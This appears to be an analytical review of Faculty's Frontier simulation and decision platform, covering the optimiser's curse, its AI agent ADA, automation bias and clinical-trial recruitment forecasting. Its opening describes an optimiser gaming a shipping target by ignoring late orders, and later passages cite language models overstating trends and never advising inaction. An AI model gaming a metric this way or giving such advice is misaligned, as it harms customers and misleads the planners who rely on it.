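An optimiser is set up to improve the objective as written, which may differ from what the organisation wants. In the warehouse example, 130 orders arrive on each day of a ten-day promotion and the staff can pick 110. The target might be the share of orders shipped within a day. If the pickers take the oldest orders first, nearly every new order is late by the second half of the promotion. An optimiser can score 85% every day by always picking that day's orders and ignoring any that are already late, because shipping a late order does not raise the score. The backlog after ten days is 200 orders either way, but under the optimiser's plan some of those customers have been waiting since the first day.

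People respond to targets in a similar way. The Data Lab, a Scottish innovation centre for data and AI, gives the example of a marketing team with an incentive to get high response rates, while the product director cares about total sales. Suppose that 30 in 100 regular customers would buy this month without an email and 31 with one, while 5 in 100 lapsed customers would buy without an email and 10 with one. The regulars respond more, so the marketing team emails them, although emailing the lapsed customers would add five times as many sales. Faculty's *Uplift models could transform marketing's customer targeting* (2021) recommended using models to identify the customers whom marketing would influence. Here the right goal depends on a causal estimate, so an organisation that gets the causes wrong will also target the wrong customers.

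The measurement period also matters. For the discount-code test, Faculty asked whether to count spending over the next 30 days or whether the customer ever made a repeat purchase, and advised choosing whichever best reflects the long-term outcome. A discount that only moved purchases from July to June would look very successful if the test counted only June spending.

One defence is to add constraints, such as a rule that no order may wait more than three days. Frontier's "policies", which monitor metrics and enforce limits, can include such rules. Another defence is to watch a measure that isn't part of the target. Neither protects against a harm that nobody foresaw. In its 2024 article on AI simulation, Faculty said that a computational twin optimises for "whatever performance metrics are important to the business", which leaves the client with the difficult task of choosing those metrics.

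### The optimiser's curse

Even with the right goal, a search through many plans tends to pick one whose score is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. Suppose that ten staffing plans are equally good, and that the simulation scores each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Each score is right on average. But the highest of the ten is probably the one with the luckiest error, and on average it looks about 1.5 better than it is. A longer search makes the problem worse:

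| Equally good plans compared | Average overestimate for the apparent best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The overestimate is smaller when one plan really is better than the others. A correction by Smith and Winkler (2007) gives figures for three plans. When the plans' true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best plan 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen plan by 0.54. When they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in its simulation.

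*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that a choice may be sound even when its estimated value is exaggerated. That is true of the ten staffing plans, since they are all equally good. But when one option is to do nothing, an inflated estimate for the new plan can persuade a firm to pay for a change that brings no benefit, because the firm knows fairly well what its present arrangements cost.

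Some of the error in a simulated score comes from the random draws in each run, and running the simulation more times reduces it. The rest comes from flaws in the model, such as a wrong guess about how fast people pick under pressure, and remains however many times the simulation runs.

### Remedies, and which ones Faculty reports

Smith and Winkler recommend *shrinking* the estimates with Bayesian statistics, which combine new evidence with what was known before. The analyst moves each estimate towards the typical result for plans of its kind, and moves the shakiest estimates furthest. Suppose that similar projects have saved £2 million on average, with a standard deviation of £2 million. Plan A is well understood, with an estimated saving of £5 million and an error of £1 million. Plan B is novel, with an estimate of £6 million and an error of £4 million. The share of the estimate's distance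 from the average that survives is

(spread of past results)² / ((spread of past results)² + (error)²).

This is 0.8 for Plan A and 0.2 for Plan B. The adjusted savings are £4.4 million for Plan A and £2.8 million for Plan B, so Plan A, which had looked second-best, is now clearly ahead. It is hard to get a realistic figure for the errors and a record of how past projects turned out.

Faculty does not list shrinkage among Frontier's features in its marketplace entry or on its product pages. Frontier offers confidence intervals, and Faculty's *Your AI Decision Agent* says that ADA, Frontier's AI agent, gives the estimated impact of each proposed step with a level of confidence. These are useful, but they don't remove the curse if the software calculates them for each plan separately. For the ten equal plans, a 90% interval around any one score contains the true value 90% of the time, but one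 around the winning score contains it only about 60% of the time.

The remedy that Faculty documents best is testing a plan across scenarios, as with the two models of the warehouse. If the newsvendor's average demand turns out to be 900 or 1,100 instead of 1,000, the order of 1,135 would cost about £2,820 or £2,890 respectively, compared with £2,540 for the best order in each case. An error of 100 units in either direction adds less than 15% to the cost, so the seller can be fairly relaxed about it. In *You don't have an AI problem. You have a decision problem*, Brookes (2026), Faculty's chief technology officer, described modelling decisions for pharmaceutical companies across thousands of scenarios and called such stress-testing "a basic responsibility" in high-stakes fields. Stress-testing guards well against errors in the assumptions that planners thought to vary, but does little to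 protect against a flaw that all the scenarios share.

A staged trial, like the one-region test of the promotion, can catch such a flaw, especially if the firm chooses the trial sites at random. The trial's data weren't used to choose the plan, so they don't contain the lucky error that made the plan look best. If all ten staffing plans performed the same as the present one, the winner would look 1.5 better in the simulation, but its average gain in trials would be zero. Faculty's marketplace entry for Frontier doesn't include randomised or staged trials. The "experimentation" in Faculty's 2022 article on causal models takes place in hypothetical worlds inside the model.

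Faculty says that Frontier checks decisions afterwards. In *The problem isn't AI. It's that decisions are invisible*, Oliver (2026), Faculty's head of product, recalled asking a large pharmaceutical company whether the previous quarter's decisions on trial design had improved its time to market. Nobody could answer, because the company had not recorded its decisions or the alternatives it had considered. Oliver wrote that Frontier links each decision to the actions and events that follow, so that an organisation can measure whether the decision changed its main metrics.

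This could be Frontier's most useful protection against the curse. A firm that records the predicted and actual gains from 50 decisions can see how optimistic its predictions are and scale down the next one. But a metric may change after a decision for some other reason. If the shop logged its 20 weeks this way, it would see fewer sales in the discount weeks and might drop a discount that works. To avoid this mistake, it would also have to log the type of week or choose some of the discount weeks at random.

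## How people use Frontier: workspaces, an AI agent and private deployment

Frontier 3, which Faculty released in October 2025, lets business users work with the simulation through a web interface called the Decision Hub, without writing code. The Hub contains Decision Spaces, shared workspaces that Faculty's engineers set up for particular decisions. In these workspaces, an AI agent called ADA answers questions and proposes options.

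### One decision, from alert to record

The warehouse promotion shows how these parts work together. The features below come from Faculty's launch announcement, its page about ADA and its G-Cloud entry, but the planner, the figures and the conversation are made up.

A week before the promotion, the planner opens the Decision Hub and sees a warning that new orders will soon wait 1.8 days, which is over the firm's one-day limit. Faculty says that ADA monitors live business events and flags breaches of a client's policies. But Pidsley and Idoine list real-time streaming among Frontier's missing capabilities, so some alerts may depend on data that arrives in batches. An overnight update would be fine for a promotion a week away, but it might be too slow for a hospital that is running out of beds.

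The planner then compares responses with colleagues in a Decision Space. Faculty documents this step well. Users can create, compare, optimise and share scenarios, and the Hub runs them on published, version-controlled twins. In this case, a colleague in sales suggests spreading the promotion over 20 days instead of 10.

| Option | Longest wait for a new order | Total waiting | Overtime |
|---|---|---|---|
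| Change nothing | 1.8 days | 3,000 order-days | none |
| Overtime during the promotion | 0.9 days | 1,000 order-days | ten days |
| Promotion spread over 20 days | 0.9 days | 1,500 order-days | none |

Both changes keep the wait under a day. The planner asks ADA what would happen if the promotion attracted a third more extra orders than expected, which would mean 140 orders a day instead of 130 in the ten-day version. In ADA's simulations, the wait reaches 1.8 days under either plan. The planner chooses overtime because the sales colleague's plan relies on the untested assumption that a longer, milder promotion would bring in the same number of orders.

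Frontier records the choice. Faculty advertises "full audit trails" and a decision logbook, but doesn't list what an entry contains. A useful entry would include the three options, the version of the twin, the forecast, the planner's reason and who approved the overtime.

### How an AI agent can answer a question

An agent could answer the planner's question about 140 orders in two ways. It could turn the question into inputs, run the simulation with them and report the output. Or the language model could write an answer directly from its training and the conversation.

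An agent that runs the simulation can still apply the increase to the wrong region, use an old version of the twin, or report the average wait without the range. It will also repeat any mistake in the twin. But a colleague can look up the inputs, rerun the scenario and find the error. If the model answers directly, there is no calculation to rerun, and "1.8 days" may be just a plausible guess.

*RehearsalBench* (2026) tested how well language models forecast the effects of changes to simulated banks. On average, every model predicted the direction of each effect correctly, but the models were less accurate about size. For three changes, including customer callbacks and a voice agent, the simulated effect fell outside the range of the models' average forecasts. No model explicitly recommended making no changes, even for two banks where no available plan was reliably better. An agent with the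 same tendency would give poor advice when a planner's best option is to change nothing.

A planner also can't judge a figure by how sensible the accompanying explanation sounds. In their stock-ordering experiments, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 justified excessive changes to its orders by describing small movements in demand as new trends. Newer models calculate much better, but the same caution applies to them.

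Running a formal model has its own risks, as Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found with 1,320 stock-ordering problems. They scored each method's profit on a scale where 1 meant meeting all demand with no leftover stock. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the results were:

| Who decides the order | All problems | Problems where some deliveries never arrive |
|---|---|---|
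| Standard formula | 0.445 | 0.154 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 | 0.353 |
| Formula, using the language model's forecasts | 0.501 | 0.218 |
| Language model, after seeing the formula's advice | 0.538 | 0.385 |

The formula assumed that every order would arrive, so it kept counting lost deliveries as stock on the way. The language model could detect that something was wrong. But when used alone, it hardly responded to costs. When the researchers made missed sales far more expensive relative to storage, the share of periods in which the model had stock left over rose only from 74% to 76%, while the formula's share rose from 47% to 60%.

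The best agent for a twin would therefore run the simulation and also point out when recent events contradict it.

Faculty's description of ADA mostly fits the first approach. Faculty says that ADA runs what-if scenarios and calls Frontier's optimisation engine when a decision is needed. It doesn't say whether ADA can also answer from the language model's general knowledge, or how a user would tell the difference. It also doesn't name the model. Its product page lists OpenAI and Gemini as integrations, but that doesn't mean ADA uses either one. The G-Cloud entry describes a smaller role for ADA, helping users navigate the tool and interpret scenarios.

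A buyer can test this by halving the number of pickers in a test copy of the twin and asking ADA the same question again. The answer should change. The buyer can also ask about something the twin doesn't cover, such as a competitor's prices, and see whether ADA reports that it has no model for that.

The specialist agents, each built for a particular field, may need closer checking than ADA. Faculty launched the first for clinical trials and promised others for supply chains, operations and finance. The agents' tasks include benchmarking and competitive intelligence, which depend on outside information. A simulation of the client's own workflow can't confirm a rival's figures, so the agent would have to show where it found them.

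### Building the model in the Developer Studio

Technical staff build and edit twins in the Developer Studio. Faculty says it has an editor, ready-made templates, and connectors to Databricks and Snowflake, two widely used data platforms. Templates save work when many firms have the same kind of process. For the warehouse, a template might supply the usual stages of receiving, picking and packing, and a connector would bring in the order records, but someone would still have to add the blocked aisles.

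According to the G-Cloud entry, clients' technical staff can develop and publish twins with command-line tools, but they need Faculty's engineers to set up Decision Spaces, input forms, dashboards and policies. An analyst at the warehouse could therefore correct the picking speed without help, but might need Faculty to set up the one-day limit on waiting. Pidsley and Idoine reported that Faculty planned tools in 2026 to reduce this dependence.

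In April, Faculty (2026) opened a marketplace of plug-ins for tasks such as loading data and validating models. Clients can contribute their own, and Faculty reviews each plug-in and tracks its versions. These checks should catch faulty software, but a plug-in that works perfectly may still be based on an assumption that is wrong for a particular business.

Hardwick writes that coding agents can now produce simulation software in minutes while an expert supplies the facts about the process. Checking the result against reality takes as long as before, because orders still have to arrive at the warehouse. A firm that can build ten digital twins in the time it used to need for one will be tempted to use some that nobody has properly tested.

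### What a private cloud protects

Frontier Fabric is the infrastructure for running Frontier in a client's own cloud account on Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure. The client holds the data and the encryption keys, and doesn't share computing, storage or networks with Faculty's other customers. It can also restrict Frontier to a private network. A hospital or drug company, for example, doesn't have to copy all its records to a database that Faculty owns, and a fault in another customer's system shouldn't expose them.

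Under this arrangement, an employee with a valid login can still misuse the data, and the client's staff can set the permissions wrongly. The client also has to decide how much access to give Faculty's engineers, who handle the hardest support cases.

The announcement of Frontier 3 doesn't specify where ADA's language model runs. If it runs outside the client's account, the planner's questions, and any data sent with them, leave the private cloud. Cloud providers offer ways to avoid this. A client with confidential data should get written confirmation of where the model runs and whether its provider keeps the prompts.

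When a contract ends, the client keeps its databases and can export its decisions as a spreadsheet-style file, but Faculty withdraws access to the software that simulated them.

Faculty is certified to ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, and ISO 9001, a standard for managing quality. Neither standard guarantees correct forecasts, and the ISO 9001 certificate covers Faculty's consulting and custom AI work but excludes the development of Frontier.

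### Whether human approval catches mistakes

Because Frontier requires a person to approve each action, its safety depends partly on how carefully people review its advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. An approval step can prevent only errors of commission, because if ADA never flags the backlog, the planner has nothing to approve or reject.

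Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how people respond to good and bad advice from an AI assistant. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles and could consult the assistant. Hidden instructions made it right on some puzzles and wrong on others, at random. In the first experiment, people with the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors.

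If those effects stayed the same at every level of AI accuracy, the assistant would help on average as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time (15 divided by 40). That threshold is low, which explains why relying on AI can be sensible. But an average gives all mistakes equal weight, even though some do more harm than others in a warehouse, and especially in a hospital.

In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on their answers to make them more careful. The rate at which people rejected faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. This was a large improvement, but people still failed to reject most of the faulty advice. Planners rarely get such quick feedback, since the results of a decision may take weeks or years to appear.

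Experiments with puzzles may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of it in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. People can also trust AI too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. A campaign against automation bias could make warehouse planners more likely to ignore good warnings.

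The best evidence for keeping a person in charge comes from a classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues. Its 69 participants managed stock for three products, with a different arrangement for each:

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI decides alone, after seeing the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Person decides, after seeing only the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| AI decides, with a person giving guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
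| Person decides, after seeing the AI's advice and reasoning | 0.534 |

People outperformed the AI working alone only when they had the final say and could see its advice and reasoning, partly because they noticed lost deliveries that it had missed. The researchers estimated that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the product, did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone. Occasional guidance was much less effective than deciding each order, which favours Frontier's approach of explicit approval. However, the experiment used only three products, and the researchers note that stronger models could narrow or reverse the gap between these arrangements. They also cite a meta-analysis in which human-AI teams often failed to beat the better of the two working separately.

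The design of the approval step probably matters more than its existence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. If the planner can accept a plan with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the software will encourage the planner to accept. Faculty promises that ADA will cut the time to a decision "from minutes to seconds". That speed is useful for finding information, but a few seconds isn't enough to review a plan for ten days of overtime.

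Faculty lists greater trust as a benefit of ADA's transparent reasoning. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. An explanation is more useful if it gives the planner something to check, such as the assumption that a milder promotion will attract the same orders.

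Talking to colleagues may be a better safeguard. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, studied nearly 300 managers and executives who forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Those who consulted ChatGPT became overconfident and less accurate, while those who talked to their peers became more cautious and made better forecasts. One company's share price is weak evidence about accuracy, because optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate in a different month, but the overconfidence matches Shaw and Nave's result.

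The shared Decision Spaces could be valuable if people use them together, but an AI tool can also make it easier to leave colleagues out. Planners at Microsoft used to spend several days meeting with data scientists and engineers to work out why a demand plan had changed. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) reports that a language model now writes the explanation and points out possible errors, so planners can finish the analysis without involving anyone else. This saves considerable time, but the meetings also gave people a chance to object.

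### What an audit trail can show

A complete audit trail would let an investigator see what the twin predicted, which alternatives the team compared, and who approved the overtime plan. This is useful when something goes wrong, because people tend to misremember what they expected once they know the result.

The log can't show whether the planner thought about the advice. If it contains 50 recommendations and 50 approvals, the advice may have been excellent, or nobody may have read it. Approval times offer a clue, especially if most are under ten seconds. A firm could learn more by including some deliberately flawed plans in training exercises and counting how many its planners catch. The log will also omit options that nobody considered and conversations in the corridor.

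According to the G-Cloud entry, software that uses Frontier's programming interface gets the simulation without the logbook or audit trails, so a client that automates decisions this way has to keep its own records. Clients can choose how long to store audit information about user activity, but they have to ask Faculty's support team for it. An organisation that expects regulators or courts to examine its decisions should try retrieving a full record in advance.

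### User reviews

Customers have published very little about their experience with Frontier, so it is hard to tell whether planners use these features as intended. Gartner Peer Insights has five reviews in total, some of which may predate Frontier 3 and ADA. Gartner requires reviewers to have an identifiable corporate email address and to certify that they don't work for the vendor or a competitor. This makes fake reviews less likely, but five people still aren't a representative sample. PeerSpot, another software review site, has no reviews on its *Faculty AI Frontier Reviews* page.

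## Planning clinical trials with Frontier

Faculty and Accenture both present clinical trials as a main use of Frontier and name the Swiss drug company Novartis as a client. A clinical trial tests a treatment on volunteers, often by comparing people who get it with people who don't. Much of the planning goes into recruiting enough volunteers on time. Hospitals and clinics, known as sites, start recruiting one by one. Staff at each site screen the patients who arrive, and some of them join the trial. A computational twin can represent this kind of workflow.

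### The decisions in a trial plan

Planners start with the protocol, which sets out the trial's goals, the doses, who may take part and how often patients must come in. They then choose countries and sites, decide when each site will open, and estimate how many patients it will recruit. According to Faculty's *Lesson 08 Novartis*, which draws on an interview with Shreeram Aradhye, Novartis's head of development, they need to know whether a site has enough suitable patients, whether it can follow the protocol, and whether other drug companies want the same patients. Aradhye recalled that Novartis, which works with hundreds of sites, used to spend weeks sending requests to each country and waiting for replies.

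If recruitment falls behind, planners can extend the trial, open more sites, enrol fewer patients or relax the rules on who may join.

Clinical trials often miss their recruitment targets. *What statistical methods are more appropriate for predicting recruitment* (Marks, Walters and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 379 trials in the journals library of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research. Of these, 37% missed their target, and 20% had to lower it. The paper also cites a survey of 69 trial statisticians, of whom only 10% used a statistical model to predict recruitment. These figures mostly describe publicly funded research, and large drug companies may plan more carefully.

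A day of delay costs less than the industry long believed. *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development* (Smith, DiMasi and Getz, 2025) traced the popular figure of $4–5 million in lost sales per day to estimates from 1993. Its analysis of 645 drugs put lost sales at about $800,000 a day. It also divided the budgets of 447 trials by their length and got about $40,000 a day for mid- and late-stage trials, or $55,716 for phase III, the large trials that usually come last before approval. The sales figure is uncertain, because the trade publication Applied Clinical Trials (2026) uses $500,000, from 2024 work by the same research centre at Tufts University. Both sales figures are averages of revenue rather than profit, and a drug that fails its trial has no sales to lose. The daily trial cost is also an average, so an extra day may add less than $55,716 if the sponsor has already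 paid for the set-up.

### The standard enrolment model

*Modelling, prediction and adaptive adjustment of recruitment in multicentre trials* (Anisimov and Fedorov, 2007) described the Poisson-gamma model, which has become the standard statistical method for predicting recruitment. Faculty does not say whether Frontier uses it.

Suppose a trial needs 400 patients and has 50 sites, each of which recruits 0.4 patients a month on average. If every site opens on the first day, they recruit 20 patients a month in total, and the trial fills in 20 months. If the sites open evenly over the first six months, they recruit only 60 patients in that time, and the other 340 take 17 more months, for a total of 23.

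The actual number varies by chance. In a *Poisson process*, patients arrive independently at a steady average rate, and the variance of the count equals its mean. If all the sites open at once, the 20-month total therefore has a standard deviation of √400, or 20 patients.

This is too optimistic, because it treats 0.4 as the true rate of every site. Some hospitals recruit far more than others, and nobody knows exactly which ones in advance. Anisimov and Fedorov's model draws each site's rate from a *gamma distribution*, a flexible curve over positive numbers. Its shape parameter, α, controls how much the sites differ. Anisimov (2008), in *Using Mixed Poisson Models in Patient Recruitment in Multicentre Clinical Trials*, interprets α as 1 divided by the square of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the rates divided by their mean). With α = 1, the standard deviation of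 the rates equals their mean. Five or six of the 50 sites would probably recruit nobody in 20 months, while the fastest ten would supply about half the patients.

For N sites with mean rate m, all open for t months, the variance of the total is

Nmt + N(m²/α)t² = 400 + 3,200 = 3,600.

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance, or 60 patients, which is three times the plain Poisson figure. Nearly all of the variance comes from differences between sites.

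A sponsor who promises a finish date has to allow for this:

| Promised finish, if all sites open at once | Chance of keeping it, plain Poisson | Chance of keeping it, Poisson-gamma |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 51% | 48% |
| 22 months | 97% | 72% |
| 24 months | over 99% | 87% |

To have a 90% chance of finishing on time, the sponsor would need to allow 21.3 months under the plain model and 24.5 months under the Poisson-gamma model. Opening the sites over six months adds about three months to both estimates. A 23-month plan therefore has roughly even odds of being late, and the sponsor would need to allow about 27.5 months for a 90% chance of finishing on time.

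The sponsor could add sites instead. Anisimov shows how to find the smallest number that meets a deadline with a given probability. For a 90% chance of finishing in 20 months, this trial needs 61 sites, all open from the start, whereas the plain Poisson model gives 54. The commercial statistics package JMP already includes a *Patient Recruitment* report, which cites the 2007 paper and shows how many extra sites a late trial needs.

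### Updating the forecast

Once the trial is running, the model combines each site's record with the average for all sites. After ten months, the estimated monthly rate for a site with k patients is (α + k) / (β + 10), where β is α divided by the mean rate, which is 2.5 months in this case. A site with 12 patients gets an estimate of 1.04 patients a month rather than its raw 1.2, and a site with none gets 0.08 rather than zero. Smith and Winkler recommend the same kind of shrinkage for the optimiser's curse.

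Suppose the trial has 160 patients at month ten instead of the expected 200. The updated rate for all 50 sites is 16.8 patients a month, so the remaining 240 would take about 14 months and the trial would finish around month 24. To bring the expected finish back to month 20, the planners need 72 patients from new sites. Eighteen typical sites would be enough if they opened at once, but 30 would be needed if they took four months to open, so an early warning is much more useful than a late one.

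Anisimov tested the method on tens of completed trials at GlaxoSmithKline, where he worked. According to *A systematic review of models to predict recruitment to multicentre clinical trials*, he concluded that it fits well when a trial has more than 20 sites. But Mountain and Sherlock (2019), in *Recruitment prediction for multi-centre clinical trials based on a hierarchical Poisson-gamma model*, showed that its prediction intervals are too narrow early in a trial, because the usual method treats the estimated values of α and β as certain. Their formula implies that a 90% interval for the rest of the 50-site trial would contain the true value only about 76% of the time if the planners calculated it after two months, and 88% after ten. They also provide a correction.

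Recruitment can also slow, for instance when sites run out of suitable patients. Urbas, Sherlock and Metcalfe (2020) saw this in cancer trials, where constant-rate models had given overly optimistic forecasts, and built a version with falling rates in *Interim recruitment prediction for multi-center clinical trials*. In *Patient recruitment forecasting in clinical trials using time-dependent Poisson-gamma model*, Anisimov and Oliver (2024), both at the drug company Amgen, suggest estimating the rates from only the last two to four months of data. They use formulas where possible, and discrete-event simulation, which Frontier also appears to use, when a trial has restrictions that the formulas can't handle.

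No version of the Poisson model can correct a bad estimate of the average recruitment rate. Marks and colleagues applied a plain Poisson model to a British trial of "booster" sessions to keep middle-aged people in deprived neighbourhoods physically active. The organisers planned to recruit 600 people in 25 months. From that plan, the model gave a 95% confidence interval of 23.1 to 27.0 months. The trial closed after 25 months with 282 people. The interval was narrow because it accounted only for random variation around the organisers' planned rate.

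### What Frontier adds, according to Faculty

Faculty promotes Frontier mainly as a way to connect decisions that trial teams usually make separately. On its clinical trials page, Faculty says planners can simulate how countries open, how sites perform and how many patients pass screening, then see the effect on speed, cost and quality. It says they can also simulate corrective actions during the trial before taking them.

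The connections could be most valuable between trials. Suppose a company plans two 50-site trials that share 20 sites, and expects each trial to recruit 0.4 patients a month from every site. If a shared site sees only 0.5 suitable patients a month in total and splits them equally, each trial loses three patients a month, and recruitment takes 23.5 months instead of 20. Neither trial's team could find this problem by checking only its own plan. Faculty lists "recruitment overlap" among the risks that Frontier can model across a company's portfolio. The company still needs a decent estimate of how many suitable patients the shared sites have.

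Technical teams build these simulations in the Frontier Life Science Developer Studio, a version of the Developer Studio for clinical trials. Scientist Live's *Faculty introduces a faster path to simulation-driven decision intelligence*, which closely follows Faculty's announcement, says that its AI agents compare reports from trial management systems, enrolment records and logs of site openings, and suggest fixes when these conflict. An error in these records can distort a forecast. For example, if a site recruited eight patients in ten months but an old record shows it as open for 20 months, the forecast will use half its true recruitment rate. The announcement gives no figures for how many such errors the agents catch.

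The Clinical Trials Scout Agent is the first of Frontier 3's specialist agents. It is harder to assess because Faculty gave few details about it at launch. A trial planner could use an agent like this to find out how long similar trials took, or which rivals are about to recruit the same patients.

*LLM-Based Agent for Competitive Landscape Mapping in Drug Asset Due Diligence* (Vinogradov, Vinogradova and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent, comparable to Faculty's Scout Agent, that looks for competitors to a given drug. On the developers' own benchmark, it found 83% of them, compared with 65% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 60% for Perplexity Labs. At one investment fund, it cut an analyst's work from 2.5 days to about three hours. *Hunt Globally* (2026) reported in February that research agents lagged behind human experts at finding drug candidates across sources in many languages. That gap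 is serious because more than 85% of patent filings come from outside the United States, though newer models may have narrowed it. Faculty has not published a comparable score for the Scout Agent, so a buyer should test it on a disease whose trials the buyer's own staff know well.

### Results at Novartis and elsewhere

Novartis was forecasting trials with its own software before it described any work with Faculty. An older Novartis document describes the Trial Footprint Optimizer, which simulates ways to divide a trial among countries and predicts enrolment. It also describes Sense, a "control tower" that predicts which studies are at risk. Novartis also developed Protocol AI, which shows protocol writers how comparable trials performed.

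Faculty says Frontier's role is to "tie it all together". A twin of the trial process would let Novartis test different ways of linking its AI tools and, eventually, connect decisions about science, operations, supply and regulation. Much of this account is in the future tense. Novartis' *Smarter decisions at scale* (July 2026) says that "trial computational twins" can help predict how a protocol will work in practice. It uses Faculty's term but doesn't name Faculty. Accenture, which now works with Faculty to deploy Frontier, named Novartis again when it completed its purchase of Faculty but gave no results.

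The published claims are these:

| Claim | Source | Evidence given | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial planning takes about 10 minutes instead of 10 weeks | Faculty | Two durations, with no client or method | Frontier |
| Trials need fewer amendments | Scientist Live | No figure or baseline | Frontier |
| Trials designed with AI are more likely to finish early | Faculty | No figure; compared with trials designed without AI | Novartis's AI tools |
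| Sites that AI picks can recruit faster and get approval sooner | Faculty | No figure; compared with other sites | Novartis's AI tools |
| Simulation makes it simpler to plan shorter trials | Novartis | No figure or baseline | Trial computational twins |

None of these is a measured result for Frontier at a named drug company. Faculty's *Life Sciences* page says that "top pharmaceutical organisations" have deployed Frontier, but doesn't name them. The page for Frontier in clinical trials also quotes Aradhye on raising everyone's performance closer to that of the best, but in the original interview he was talking about AI in Novartis's trials generally.

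The claim about 10 minutes is the most specific, but the ten weeks and the ten minutes probably measure different things. Ten weeks of planning would include meetings, disagreements and waiting for hospitals to reply, while software can generate a set of scenarios in ten minutes. Even if a company saved all ten weeks, that would be only about 6% of the average phase III trial, which *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* puts at 3.3 years. In the 50-site example, the gap between the average finish date and a reliable one is longer than ten weeks. Faster planning would help more if the team used the time saved to compare more plans and chose a better one.

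The two comparisons at Novartis also have a problem like the one with the shop's discounts. Teams may have tried AI first on newer trials or easier diseases, which would have finished early anyway. If AI-selected sites recruit faster than rejected ones, the software can distinguish good sites from bad, but experienced planners can do that too. It would be fairer to compare the AI-selected sites with the sites those planners would have chosen.

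It is also difficult to attribute faster trials to any one tool. In Novartis's *Founded on quality data*, an employee credits SENSE, the company's in-house control tower, for trials that ran ahead of plan and ended early. If Novartis's trials speed up further, Frontier will be one of several possible reasons. Novartis could learn something about Frontier's accuracy fairly cheaply by back-testing it on finished trials and comparing its forecasts with those of the simpler Poisson-gamma model.

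### Fast sites and narrow trials

A plan that fills a trial quickly can still recruit the wrong mix of patients. Suppose that half of the 50 sites are city teaching hospitals, which each recruit 0.6 patients a month, and half are small-town hospitals, which each recruit 0.2. Over 20 months, the city hospitals would recruit 300 patients and the small-town hospitals would recruit 100. But 34 city hospitals could recruit all 400, so an optimiser set to use as few sites as possible would drop the small-town hospitals.

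If 10% of the city patients and 30% of the small-town patients are over 75, the number of over-75s in the trial falls from 60 to 40. If half of them take the drug, and it seriously harms one in 20 people of that age, the chance of seeing no such harm in the trial rises from 21% to 36%. Doctors would then have less warning when prescribing the drug to older people.

Past data can make this worse. Marks and colleagues list age, deprivation, immigration status and attitudes to research among the factors that affect recruitment. A model trained on previous trials may therefore favour places where recruitment was easy before. *Dr. Agent will see you now* (Mijuk, 2020) describes a planned Novartis application to look for gaps, inconsistencies and hidden bias in the company's internal data.

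Sponsors sometimes narrow a trial's patient population deliberately. *Revolutionizing Clinical Trials* (2025) argues that AI can help trials target the patients most likely to benefit, which may give a clearer answer with fewer people. This design is legitimate if the sponsor says whom the result applies to. The choice of hospitals can also narrow the population, and the sponsor may not notice.

The corrective actions also carry risks. Faculty's examples include adjusting enrolment targets and changing eligibility criteria. If a trial with 400 patients has a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit, stopping at 300 cuts that to about 80%. Those 300 patients would have taken the same risks for a less reliable answer. Looser criteria could admit people whom the drug is more likely to harm, and stricter ones could exclude people who will later need it. A recruitment simulation can estimate how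 many weeks such a change saves, but not whether it is safe.

Doctors, statisticians and safety staff normally raise these objections. In *AI won’t fix clinical trials until we redesign how decisions are made*, Kirby (2026), a vice president at Faculty, imagines a drug company in 2032 that no longer puts them in separate departments. Small teams design a trial in a day, and drugs reach phase III results nearly 40% faster. These figures are hypothetical. He makes a good point that a protocol passed from department to department can end up as a compromise nobody would have chosen. But a separate safety team can object without worrying about the recruitment deadline, and a company that merges it into a faster process should protect that independence in another way.

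Better planning can also widen trials, which is the best reply to the worry about narrow ones. Novartis says better targeting of sites supports "faster and more representative enrollment", and Faculty says the sites AI picks for Novartis supply the diversity each protocol requires. Neither company gives figures, but the reasoning is sound. If the sponsor in the example required at least 80 patients over 75, the cheapest plan that still finishes in 20 months would need 17 city hospitals and 50 small-town ones, or 67 sites instead of 34. That is expensive, but the sponsor can see the price and decide whether to pay it. Shrinkage also helps, because it starts a hospital with no record at the average rate instead of making it look like a poor choice.

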